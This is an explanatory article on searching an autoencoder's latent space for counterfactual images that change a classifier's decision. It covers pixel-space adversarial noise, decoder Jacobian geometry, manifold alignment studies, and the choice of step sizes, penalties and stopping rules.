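# Searching an Autoencoder's Latent Space for Interpretable Changes to a Classifier's Input

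## What changing an image can reveal about a classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. The network learns from labelled examples and stores what it learns in thousands or millions of numerical weights, which nobody can interpret just by reading them. One way to find out what the classifier responds to is to change a picture and watch the scores. If lengthening one stroke of a handwritten 4 changes the answer to "9", then the answer depends on that stroke. A changed picture used as an explanation in this way is called a counterfactual image, because it shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to give another answer.

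A search that adjusts an image's pixels directly can usually change the classifier's answer, but the changes tend to look like faint noise, and people learn very little from them. Many researchers therefore use an autoencoder, a second network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and have the search adjust the compressed version instead. The resulting changes are more often ones a person can name.

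### Pixels, scores and gradients

A grey-scale image is a grid of brightness values. Each digit in MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 handwritten training examples, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black background) and 1 (white ink). Colour needs three values per pixel, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 numbers. For two classes, say 4 and 9, a classifier f can reduce an image's list of numbers x to one raw score s, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into a probability of "9". A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and the images with that score form the decision boundary.

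Brightening one pixel very slightly, while leaving the other 783 alone, raises or lowers the score at some rate. The 784 rates, one for each pixel, make up the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains the network, computes them all in one pass. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, but here we keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to change the image.

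Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient as a map of which pixels matter. They justified this by noting that any smooth score is approximately linear near the starting image. A small change η therefore adds about w·η to the score, where w is the gradient and w·η is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products. The maps tend to highlight the object, but only roughly. *SmoothGrad* (2017) is a method for reducing the visual noise in these raw gradient maps.

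### Turning a 4 into a 9

A person asked to turn a 4 into a 9 will close the gap at the top. In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) gave a computer the same task. They trained a classifier to tell 4s from 9s, then changed each image along the gradient with respect to its pixels until the classifier gave both digits equal probability. The search changed 96.9% of the pixels on average, most of them very slightly, including some at the edges of the image, where no digit has any ink.

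To see why, suppose the gradient entries have an average size of 0.25 (an invented figure) and the 4 starts with a raw score of −2, which is a 12% probability of "9". Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the score, and ignoring that a black pixel cannot get darker, adds 0.02 × 0.25 × 784, or 3.9, to the score. The probability of "9" rises to 87%, though the resulting speckle is hard to see because each pixel changes by only about five grey levels out of 255. Drawing the missing stroke instead, by turning ten pixels from black to white at the same 0.25 each, adds only 2.5 and gives a probability of 62%. The straight-line distance between the original and changed lists of pixel values is 3.2 for the stroke and 0.56 for the speckle, so a search for the nearest image with a different answer will find the speckle.

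Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument in general form. With n pixels, an average weight of m and a shift of ε per pixel, the score moves by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. They tested this on a simple model, a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. The shifts are visible, but people can still read the digits easily, and the pattern of shifts has no recognizable connection to 3s and 7s.

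Training also leaves some of the gradient more or less random. In a network that gives each pixel its own first-layer weights, a training example changes those weights in proportion to the pixel's brightness, so the weights for a corner pixel that is black in every example keep their random starting values. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) describes a more general result by Melamed and colleagues. If the data lie in a flat, low-dimensional slice of the input space, the gradient in directions leading out of the slice is large and hardly changes from its initial value. Even without training, a single small gradient step flips the answer of most convolutional networks with random weights, fixed depth and smooth activation functions, as Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. The step's size relative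 to the image shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, which is essentially the smallest it could be.

Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to trained networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow's assumption that the network behaves like a straight-line function along the way to the altered image, and found more bends in that direction than in a random one. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different account, summarised in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, in which the noise contains patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class in the training data. They trained a model only on images altered in this way, such as birds changed until a classifier called them bicycles, and it did well on unaltered pictures. If Ilyas and colleagues are right even in part, some of the speckle on the 4 correctly shows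 what the classifier uses, and the only problem is that people can't read it.

### One formula for explaining and for fooling

The usual starting point for counterfactual explanations is a law-review article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their leading example is a bank customer who learns that the bank refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. To compute such statements they keep the trained classifier fixed and look for a new input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

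λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a classification loss, which is zero when the classifier gives x′ the desired score y′. The second is the distance between x′ and the original x. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the procedure raises it step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

No term in the sum measures whether the change explains anything. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already searched for small changes that alter a classifier's output, but their aim was to show that hardly perceptible changes make a network misclassify a picture. An image is adversarial if such a change alters the classifier's answer but not the image's true class. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial image "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested distinguishing the two by choosing a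 better distance and by requiring x′ to be something that could exist in the world.

Their chosen distance adds up the absolute changes, dividing each by how much that variable typically varies in the data. This favours changing a few variables a lot over changing many a little, which suits incomes and exam grades but helps less with pixels. When Balasubramanian and colleagues used it on their images of 4s and 9s, it still altered 46.5% of the pixels, compared with 60.0% for a plain search that only kept brightness within the legal range. Changing few pixels also doesn't guarantee an intelligible change. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, cite work by Su and colleagues, who fooled networks in most cases by altering a single pixel.

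Browne and Swift are also unconvinced by the "possible world" condition, since adversarial images still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed. They argue that the two searches are formally the same and differ only in what the variables mean. Income, for example, means something to a loan applicant, while the brightness of a single pixel doesn't mean anything to anyone.

That seems to explain why pixel searches disappoint, but it does not give a definition. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, supplies one in which the classifier must get an adversarial image wrong but may get a counterfactual right or wrong. Freiesleben argues for this by imagining a perfect classifier. One could still find the nearest 9 to a given 4, so counterfactuals would exist, but adversarial images would not. By this standard,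 the speckled 4 that the classifier calls a 9 is adversarial, while a 4 with its top closed has become a 9 and the classifier is correct to call it one. The formula does not include the true class, which only a person looking at the result can supply, so a program that minimises the sum cannot distinguish the two kinds of image.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, report that gradient-based explainers still often produce adversarial noise. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, disagree with Browne and Swift, arguing that a distance can solve this problem if it tracks what people see. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, add a third condition, that x′ must be reasonably probable as a member of the new class. Meeting this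 condition requires some model of what pictures of that class look like.

### What an autoencoder adds

An autoencoder is one such model, made of two networks trained together. The encoder E turns an image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code z = E(x), and the decoder g turns a code back into an image. Training needs no labels. It adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction g(E(x)) match the original, usually by minimising the reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between the two images summed over all pixels and averaged over the training images.

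The short code in the middle, called the bottleneck, prevents the networks from just copying the image, as they could if the code were as long as the image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) compresses the 784 pixels of each MNIST digit into 64 numbers. With so few numbers, the loss is lowest when the code records features that differ from digit to digit and affect many pixels at once, such as slant, thickness and the position of the strokes. Independent speckle on 784 pixels would take 784 numbers to record, so most of it is lost and the decoder never learns to reproduce it.

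A plain autoencoder doesn't constrain where its codes lie, so they may be scattered over the latent space with gaps between them. A code from a gap can decode to an image that isn't a digit. The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling, addresses this by making the code slightly random. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every latent number, and the decoder receives a random draw, μ + σ·ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. Because the decoder must reconstruct the image from any such draw, nearby codes come to decode to similar images. A second term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes distributions that differ from the standard normal, which pulls the codes into one region around zero and discourages gaps. A random point in that region should then decode to a plausible image. The VAE may offer little advantage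 for explaining a digit classifier, since Balasubramanian and colleagues tried both kinds of autoencoder and found little difference between them.

Geometrically, each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and nearly all points in that space look like television static. Realistic images lie on a thin, curved sheet within it, called the data manifold. From any point on the sheet, a small move in certain directions still gives a realistic image. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) calls these directions the tangent space and notes that random noise is, with high probability, at right angles to it, because the sheet has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. If the sheet has 512 dimensions and the pixel space has 196,608, on average only 0.26% of a random direction's squared length lies along the sheet, which corresponds to an angle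 of about 87 degrees.

A classifier's gradient can line up with the sheet better than random noise does, but accuracy alone does not make it line up well. The same paper found that under standard training the alignment gets worse as the network fits its labels more closely, and that adversarial training, which includes altered images among the examples, improves it. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a plain pixel search against a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained this way turns a 9 into a 4 or a 7 by deleting part of its loop. So one can get readable changes without an autoencoder, but only by training a different classifier, which doesn't help someone understand the one they already have.

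The decoder leaves the classifier alone and restricts the search instead. Everything it can draw lies on a sheet with no more dimensions than the code has numbers, and that sheet approximates the data manifold. A latent search changes z rather than x, step by step, until f(g(z)) reaches the chosen score. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiment this turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong, much as a person would. Balasubramanian and colleagues' version altered 29.7% of the pixels, all of them around the digit. (Why the same classifier gradient gives such different results once it passes through a decoder is the subject of the next section.)

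Restricting the search to the latent space also has drawbacks. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example in which a latent search with a weak VAE fails to produce a valid 4 from a 9. That failure is easy to spot, but a counterfactual that looks fine can still mislead. Suppose a classifier relies partly on the length of a stroke and more heavily on a faint speckle that one scanner leaves on its 9s, and the autoencoder discards the speckle. The latent search then lengthens the stroke until the classifier's answer flips, and the reader gets a plausible but badly incomplete idea of how the classifier works. The decoder makes the change readable, but it also limits which changes can appear, and the finished image doesn't show how much of it comes from the classifier and how much from the decoder. Finding that out requires separate tests of faithfulness, which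 measure how closely the displayed change matches what the classifier responds to.

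## Why searching latent codes changes visible content

If a latent search and a pixel search start from the same image and use the same classifier, they have the same pixel gradient at the first step. The latent search multiplies that gradient by a matrix that depends only on the decoder. This removes most of the speckle and keeps changes such as a longer stroke.

### From a pixel gradient to a change in the image

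In its simplest form, which Goldwasser and Hooker use, the search repeats one update:

z ← z + η ∇f(g(z))

Here η is a small step size, and ∇f(g(z)) is the latent gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each latent number increases. The update's effect on the picture depends on the pixel gradient G and the decoder's Jacobian J, a table of rates with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. If a decoder turns 64 latent numbers into a 784-pixel digit, its Jacobian has 784 rows and 64 columns. Each column is a picture of how fast each pixel brightens or darkens as one latent number increases. One column might show ink appearing in the gap at the top of a 4.

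By the chain rule, the rate at which a latent number changes the score is the sum, over all pixels, of its column times the pixel gradient. Doing this for every column gives the latent gradient JᵀG, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The search therefore changes the code by ηJᵀG. The decoder converts a small change of code into a change of image through J, so

image change ≈ η JJᵀG

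*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula and compares it with the pixel search, which changes the image by ηG. The only difference is the matrix JJᵀ. The formula's error shrinks with the square of η. The search makes the picture by decoding the new code rather than by using the formula, so the result is always an image the decoder can produce.

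Multiplying by Jᵀ removes most of the speckle. Where a column shows a patch of ink and the gradient randomly mixes positive and negative values, their products largely cancel. Any part of G perpendicular to all the columns contributes zero. The 64 columns span at most 64 of the 784 dimensions, so the multiplication removes at least 720. Multiplying by J then makes the image change a weighted sum of the 64 column pictures.

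The remaining directions are not weighted equally. The singular value decomposition of J gives a set of perpendicular image directions, each with a stretch factor σ. Moving one unit in the matching latent direction moves the image by σ units. If the pixel gradient has a component c along one of these image directions, the latent step moves the image by ησ²c along it, because Jᵀ and J each contribute one factor of σ. A direction with a stretch factor of 3 therefore gets 900 times the weight of one with a factor of 0.1.

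The strongly stretched directions tend to be the ones in which the training images differ most. Handwritten digits, for example, vary a lot in slant and thickness and very little in their corner pixels. For a linear decoder whose codes follow a standard normal distribution, JJᵀ is exactly the covariance matrix of the decoded images. A VAE's decoder is not linear, but training pulls the codes towards a standard normal, so something similar should hold around each image.

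This weighting can mislead a reader. Suppose slant has σ = 3 and c = 1, while stroke length has σ = 1 and c = 3. The step changes slant by 9η and stroke length by 3η, and each change adds 9η to the score. The picture shows mostly a change in slant, although the classifier is three times as sensitive to stroke length. An autoencoder that scaled slant differently would give a different picture of the same classifier.

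Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* by multiplying the latent gradient by the inverse of a matrix, which is JᵀJ for an ordinary decoder. The image change is then proportional to J(JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀG, which is the pixel gradient without the components the decoder can't produce. The remaining components keep their original proportions, so slant and stroke length in the example would change in the ratio 1 to 3.

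### A classifier with two pixels

A simple example has images with only two pixels and a classifier with the score f(x) = x₁ + 10x₂, whose decision boundary is where the score is zero. Brightness can be negative here to keep the arithmetic short. Every realistic image has x₂ = 0, much as the corner pixels of MNIST images are always black. The starting image, (−1, 0), has a score of −1.

The pixel gradient is (1, 10) everywhere. The shortest path to the boundary follows this gradient for 1/√101, or about 0.10, and ends at (−0.99, 0.099). The first pixel hardly changes, and the path is at 84 degrees to the line of realistic images.

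A decoder for these images needs only one latent number, with g(z) = (z, 0). Its Jacobian is the single column (1, 0), so JᵀG is 1 and JJᵀG is (1, 0). The search raises z from −1 to 0 and reaches the image (0, 0). This change has length 1, ten times as long as the pixel change, but every image along the way is realistic.

The point (0, 0) better shows how realistic images pass from one class to the other, since the score of a realistic image is just x₁. However, the latent search would also end at (0, 0) if the 10 in the formula were 0 or 1,000. Classifiers with these different values agree on every realistic image, so realistic training data can't distinguish them, but they would behave very differently if the second pixel became faulty. The latent result alone doesn't show how the classifier would respond to such a fault.

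### When realistic images lie on a curve

If the data lie on a straight line, changing the latent code can move the decoder's output in the same direction everywhere. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the direction varies. The data lie on a parabola in a plane, a generator with one latent number traces the curve, and a one-layer classifier separates the two classes with a straight boundary. The paper's latent search, which also penalizes distance from the starting point, follows the parabola until it crosses the boundary. An adversarial search from the same point leaves the curve and crosses the boundary where there are no data.

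If the parabola is x₂ = x₁², then g(z) = (z, z²) and its Jacobian J is the column (1, 2z). This column points horizontally at the bottom of the curve, where z = 0, and rises two units for each unit across at z = 1. Because the allowed direction changes along the curve, the search has to recompute J at every step and should take small steps.

A curve can also stop the latent search. For example, the score f(x) = x₂ − 1 is positive above height 1. At the bottom of the curve, (0, 0), the pixel gradient points straight up, but changing z moves the decoder's output only sideways, so JᵀG is zero and a latent search that starts there does not move. If it starts from z = 0.1 instead, it climbs the right arm to (1, 1). A pixel search from (0, 0) goes directly to (0, 1), a point inside the bowl that resembles no data. A latent search can therefore fail, or depend heavily on its starting point, even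 when the classifier is linear.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared input-space and latent searches on a helix in three-dimensional space, with one class on the upper half and the other on the lower. The helix's shape is known exactly, so they could calculate how far each result lay from it. Over 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance was 2.34 for input-space searches and 0.01 for latent searches.

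In latent searches on real images, turning 4s into 9s closed the gap at the top while stroke width and slant stayed the same. Slant presumably has a large stretch factor in these images too, but that has no effect if the classifier's gradient has almost no component in that direction. On chest X-rays, with a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the search mostly brightened the centre of the picture, which made the heart look bigger.

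### How far pixel attacks stray from realistic images

These explanations depend on the assumption that ordinary adversarial images lie off the data manifold. Many researchers believed this in 2018, but there was little direct evidence. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the assumption by building a dataset whose manifold they knew. Their FONTS images show the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. A differentiable program draws the letters, so it can serve as a perfect decoder. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, classified as male or female).

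Stutz and colleagues attacked small convolutional classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial letter, they searched for the closest image the program could draw, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. This was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the perturbation. They conclude that the attacks leave the manifold almost at right angles. The result was similar on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

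The distances show that the attacks leave the manifold, but they are weaker evidence about the angle than they seem. With letter and typeface fixed, the sheet has six dimensions (two each for shift and shear, one each for scale and rotation) in a space of 784 pixels. Random noise would keep more than 99% of its length when projected onto the directions perpendicular to the sheet, or about 97% with the 50-neighbour approximation. The experiment therefore can't easily distinguish a gradient that points away from the manifold from one that is unrelated to it.

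Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect right angles. After successful training, the loss is close to zero for almost all realistic images, so it barely changes along the manifold. A gradient is perpendicular to any direction in which the function stays constant, so the gradient of the loss must point off the manifold. This argument is strong deep inside a class but weaker near a decision boundary, where a counterfactual search has to go, because the loss does change there from one realistic image to the next.

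Their other main finding is a problem for latent search. They changed each number in the latent codes by up to 0.3, rather than changing pixels, and looked for images that the classifier misclassified. On the real datasets they used VAE-GANs, which are VAEs trained with an additional network that tries to tell decoded images from real ones. They used a separate model for each class so that an altered 8 would remain an 8. The attacks were harder to find than pixel attacks, but they existed on every dataset. One removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. On CelebA many of the results were not very realistic, because the VAE-GANs approximated faces poorly.

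These on-manifold adversarial images seem to be ordinary mistakes. As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, the classifiers made fewer errors on test images and the latent attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. Training on the latent attacks also lowered the test error, at least where the decoder was good. A latent search used to explain a classifier may therefore find a clear, realistic change that doesn't alter the true class. The matrix JJᵀ removes changes the decoder can't produce, but the decoder can produce a pullover without a collar, so that change remains.

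### How much of the gradient a decoder can draw

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* includes the comparison with random noise that the distance measurements lack. Its test also starts from a known manifold. A VAE with ten latent dimensions, trained on MNIST, generated new 32-by-32-pixel digits, and an auxiliary classifier labeled them. These digits all lie on a ten-dimensional manifold in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space, and the columns of the decoder's Jacobian span the tangent space at each digit.

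A new convolutional network learned to classify the generated digits with more than 99% accuracy. The test projects this network's pixel gradient onto the tangent space and divides the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. For random noise, this fraction is about √(10/1024), or 0.1. It averaged 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for the gradient multiplied by the image pixel by pixel, a common way to make explanation maps. For the gradient of an adversarially trained network, it averaged 0.68.

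The fraction compares lengths, so the ordinary network's 0.31 corresponds to about 10% of the squared length. JᵀG depends only on the tangent part, so a latent search with this decoder would ignore the other 90%. The exact percentages apply only to this artificial dataset, whose digits were made so that the decoder can produce them. Enlarging the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the fraction for every kind of explanation tested, which suggests that alignment gets harder as the number of pixels grows relative to the dimension of the manifold.

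People can see the difference between the tangent and perpendicular parts. In a user study with 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent part as more structured 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. When they compared two explanation maps of the same digit, they chose the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions were close (0.38 and 0.32). This fits the idea that latent searches look meaningful because they keep only the tangent part.

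However, even a random direction within the tangent space produces a structured picture, though that picture has nothing to do with the classifier. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* therefore treats alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. The paper's shorter version, published in 2023, words the hypothesis more cautiously, calling aligned maps more "perceptually-aligned" where the earlier version called them more "structured and explanatory". The same caution applies to latent search, since any small change to the code will produce a structured-looking change in the image.

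The longer version also proves that a classifier with no errors can have a gradient that lies in the tangent space for nearly half of the images and is perpendicular to it for nearly half. For the perpendicular group, JᵀG is zero, so a latent search would have no slope to follow at its first step, though a pixel search would.

### What an invertible generator guarantees

Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, state the link between latent steps and the manifold as a theorem. It requires a generator g that is a diffeomorphism from the latent space to the data manifold, which means that each code corresponds to exactly one point on the manifold and that the map is smooth in both directions. It also requires a differentiable loss on the manifold. Under these conditions, taking a gradient step of size λ in the latent space and decoding the result is equivalent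 to taking a gradient step along the manifold itself, up to an error proportional to λ². (Raising a classifier's score is the same as lowering a loss equal to minus the score.)

A gradient step goes in the direction that gains the most per unit of distance, so the theorem depends on how distance is measured on the manifold. Winkler and colleagues use the metric that the generator carries over from the latent space, which measures an image change by the length of the code change that produces it. A large change in slant is therefore short if a small code change produces it. With ordinary pixel distance, the steepest direction along the manifold would be the tangent part of the pixel gradient, as in the simple form of Pegios and colleagues' correction. In the earlier example, a gradient step changes slant and stroke length in the ratio 9 to 3 under the theorem's metric and 1 to 3 under pixel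 distance.

The theorem's guarantee of realism is limited because it assumes that the generator's outputs are the data manifold. If the generator can also produce unrealistic images, the search can reach them. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't strictly meet the theorem's other assumption either. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that its encoder inverts its decoder on the data only if training is perfect and the code has exactly as many dimensions as the data manifold. Winkler and colleagues' method did better than several alternatives, but their experiments were on proteins, so they don't show how well the approximation holds for image classifiers.

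Generators that are invertible by design have a different limitation. A normalizing flow is a network with as many latent numbers as pixels, built so that every image, including a speckled one, has exactly one code. None of the stretch factors is zero, so JJᵀ can weaken a direction but can't remove it.

The two-pixel classifier shows how much this matters. Replace its decoder with g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, εz₂), which is invertible for any ε above zero. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, the images now form a thin band around the line x₂ = 0, with a typical spread of ε. Starting again from (−1, 0), the latent search ends in these places:

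| Stretch factor ε | Final image | Share of the score gain that comes from x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a pixel search) | (−0.99, 0.099) | 99% |
| 0.1 | (−0.50, 0.050) | 50% |
| 0.01 | (−0.01, 0.001) | 1% |
| 0 (the original decoder) | (0, 0) | 0% |

At ε = 0.1, the generator shrinks the second direction tenfold, but the classifier is ten times as sensitive to it, so the two pixels contribute equally. The search is reliable only when the generator shrinks unrealistic directions by more than the classifier amplifies them.

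A theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues describes when this suppression becomes strong. It assumes a well-trained flow and data that form a layer of thickness δ around a lower-dimensional surface. To match such data, the flow must squeeze the broad normal distribution of its codes into this layer, so the stretch factors across the layer must be small. As δ goes to zero, so does the corresponding part of JJᵀ. A similar result holds for autoencoders and for generative adversarial networks, another type of image generator, but its proof assumes that the generator can already draw every point on the surface. Real data have some thickness, so the unrealistic directions keep some weight. In flows trained on image datasets, JJᵀ had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as the theorem would suggest.

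Recent methods still rely on this kind of suppression. For example, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) searches the latent spaces of large pretrained generators, most of them diffusion or flow models, to keep its counterfactuals close to realistic images.

Pegios and colleagues object that small steps in a simple latent space can still lead away from the data. They trained a flow and a VAE on a curved surface with a hole in the middle, where there were no training points. The flow represented the hole poorly, and its search paths went straight across. Plain gradient steps in the VAE's latent space also strayed from the data. Their method uses a decoder whose uncertainty is high far from the training codes, and it adds this uncertainty to the measure of distance. This makes paths across the hole longer, so the search avoids them unless there is no better way. However, the search progresses more slowly.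 On census records, with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, plain latent steps had a flip rate of 99% after 50 steps, compared with 70% for the version that uses only the decoder's geometry. That version reached 96% after 100 steps.

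## Setting the objective, the steps and the stopping rule

As the census example shows, a search's flip rate can depend heavily on its step limit. Whoever runs the search also chooses a step size, a target score and whether to penalize large changes. These settings affect the final picture as well as the flip rate, so readers need to know them to interpret the picture.

### The basic search

The search needs a trained classifier f, an encoder E and a decoder g. All their weights stay fixed, and only the code z changes.

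1. Encode the image to get the starting code, z = E(x).
2. Decode the code to get an image, g(z). On the first pass, this is the reconstruction.
3. Score the image with the classifier, f(g(z)). If there are several classes, use the score of the target class.
4. Save the code, the image and the score.
5. Stop if the score has reached the target or the search has reached its step limit.
6. Backpropagate from the score through the classifier to the pixels, and then through the decoder to the code. The result is the latent gradient.
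7. Move z a small distance along the gradient, or against it if the score should fall, and go back to step 2.

It is best to compare the final image with the reconstruction rather than the original, because the autoencoder has already changed the image before the search begins.

The saved path can reveal classifier errors that the first and last images alone don't show. When Joshi and colleagues searched for a way to turn a handwritten 5 into a 7, the classifier's prediction changed from 5 to 8 before it reached 7. Some of the images classified as 8 already looked like 7s to a person. In another search, meant to turn a 1 into a 2, a minor smudge was enough to change the prediction to 8.

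### Four versions of the search

The basic search does not specify what the steps should improve. The table compares the choices made in four methods: xGEMs (Joshi and colleagues), Latent-CF (Balasubramanian and colleagues), Latent Shift (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, 2021) and Counterfactual Attacks (Goldwasser and Hooker). In the table, d is a distance between images, ℓ is a loss that is small when the score is close to the one requested, y′ is the target class or score, and p is a target probability.

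| Version | How the code changes | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| xGEMs | Repeated steps that lower d(x, g(z)) + λ·ℓ(f(g(z)), y′) | The classifier gives the target class |
| Latent-CF | Repeated steps that lower ℓ(f(g(z)), p) | The probability is within a set tolerance of p |
| Latent Shift | z + λ∇f(g(z)), with the gradient computed once, at z = E(x) | A search over λ has changed the score by a chosen amount |
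| Counterfactual Attacks | z ← z + η∇f(g(z)), with a new gradient at every step | The score reaches y′ |

The symbol λ has two meanings in this table. In xGEMs, it weights the class loss, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, so a larger λ permits a larger change to the image. In Latent Shift, it is the step length. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) applies λ to the penalty instead of the class loss, so a larger λ means a smaller change. The printed xGEMs algorithm has a sign error. It adds the gradient of the sum to the latent code, which would increase the sum, so an implementation should subtract the gradient instead.

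### Whether to penalize distance

A distance penalty discourages changes that don't help alter the classifier's answer, but its weight is hard to choose. Without the penalty, a search meant to remove a smile could also change the person's hair, because the objective wouldn't penalize it.

If the weight λ on the classification loss is too small, the score levels off short of the target, and more steps won't help. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows this. Its decoder has one latent number, z, which equals the raw score, and the search starts at z = −1, where the probability of the target class is 27%. Suppose the search minimizes (z + 1)² + λ·log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the squared distance from the start plus λ times the usual classification loss, and runs until it settles. With λ = 1 it settles at z = −0.67, where the probability is only 34%. With λ = 4 it settles exactly on the decision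 boundary, and with λ = 10 it settles past the boundary, at 66%.

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) uses a simple procedure to set λ for searches on the input itself. It starts with λ = 1 and runs 1,000 steps. If the classifier's answer hasn't changed, it doubles λ and tries again, repeating until the answer changes. A value of λ from one paper is rarely useful in another because it depends on the units of the distance. Joshi and colleagues used 0.01 in their face example, but a distance that sums errors over thousands of pixels can be far larger than a classification loss.

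Goldwasser and Hooker leave out the penalty. They argue that there is no good rule for setting its weight for images, and that pixel distances exclude some reasonable explanations. If a classifier responds to lighting, for example, the right counterfactual changes nearly every pixel, and a penalty that favours sparse changes would rule it out. They also note that minimizing a sum of two terms doesn't guarantee the requested score. Every image their own search returns reaches that score, but with a step limit the search may return nothing.

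Their search still tends to stay near the original, because it starts at the original's code and stops at the first code that reaches the target. If the score were linear in z, the gradient would always point the same way, and this first code would also be the nearest one with the target score. Real networks are not linear, so the path can bend and add unnecessary changes to the image. I expect this to matter most for images that start far from the boundary.

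A penalty can also apply to the code rather than the image. *SCE-LITE-HQ* penalizes both the sum of the absolute changes in the latent numbers and the straight-line distance between the codes. Like the latent gradient, this type of penalty favours directions that the decoder stretches strongly. A penalty on the image instead compares g(z) with the original x, so it starts above zero, and part of the search may go into repairing the reconstruction.

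Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, indicate how large the reconstruction's share can be. They wanted to explain why a classifier is unsure of an image, so their target was a high competency score, which estimates how likely the classifier is to be right. They compared a pixel search with a latent search on 600 unfamiliar or degraded pictures of German speed-limit signs. Both searches had a distance penalty, a target threshold and a step limit.

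The latent search's images were much more realistic than the pixel search's. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of images is from a set of real ones, was 8.5, against 83.6. However, their perceptual distance from the originals was 0.47, against 0.01 for the pixel search. Reconstruction without any search already gave a distance of 0.49, so almost all of the latent search's distance came from reconstruction. A penalty on the code can't reduce this part, because the penalty is zero at the reconstruction. The latent search reached the threshold for every sign, but the competency score depends partly on how well the same autoencoder reconstructs an image, and reconstruction alone reached the threshold for 75% of the signs.

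### How far to move at each step

The latent gradient describes the score accurately only near the current code, so large steps can fail even when the direction is right. Suppose one latent number, a, controls the length of a stroke and another, b, controls its curl, and the raw score is

s = −2 + 2a − a² + ab

The curl has no effect on the score when the stroke has zero length. The search starts at a = b = 0, where the probability is 12%. With a step size of η = 0.1, it crosses the decision boundary after 13 steps, at a length of 1.18 and a curl of 0.90. With η = 1, the score after every step is exactly −2, its starting value, while the code keeps moving further away, and the curl reaches 14 by the sixth step.

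On real images, a step size η that is too large can make the score jump up and down, make neighbouring images on the saved path look unrelated, or push the final score far beyond the target. If η is too small, the score rises steadily but the search runs out of steps before reaching the target. Halving η whenever the score gets worse fixes most of the problems caused by too large a step size.

If f returns a probability q, its gradient can also be tiny because it contains the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at the boundary but only 0.001 when q is 0.001. A search that starts from a confidently classified image may therefore hardly move. The gradient of the raw score doesn't have this factor, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log q, contains 1 − q instead, which is close to 1 at the start of such a search. *Counterfactual Training* uses cross-entropy for all its searches.

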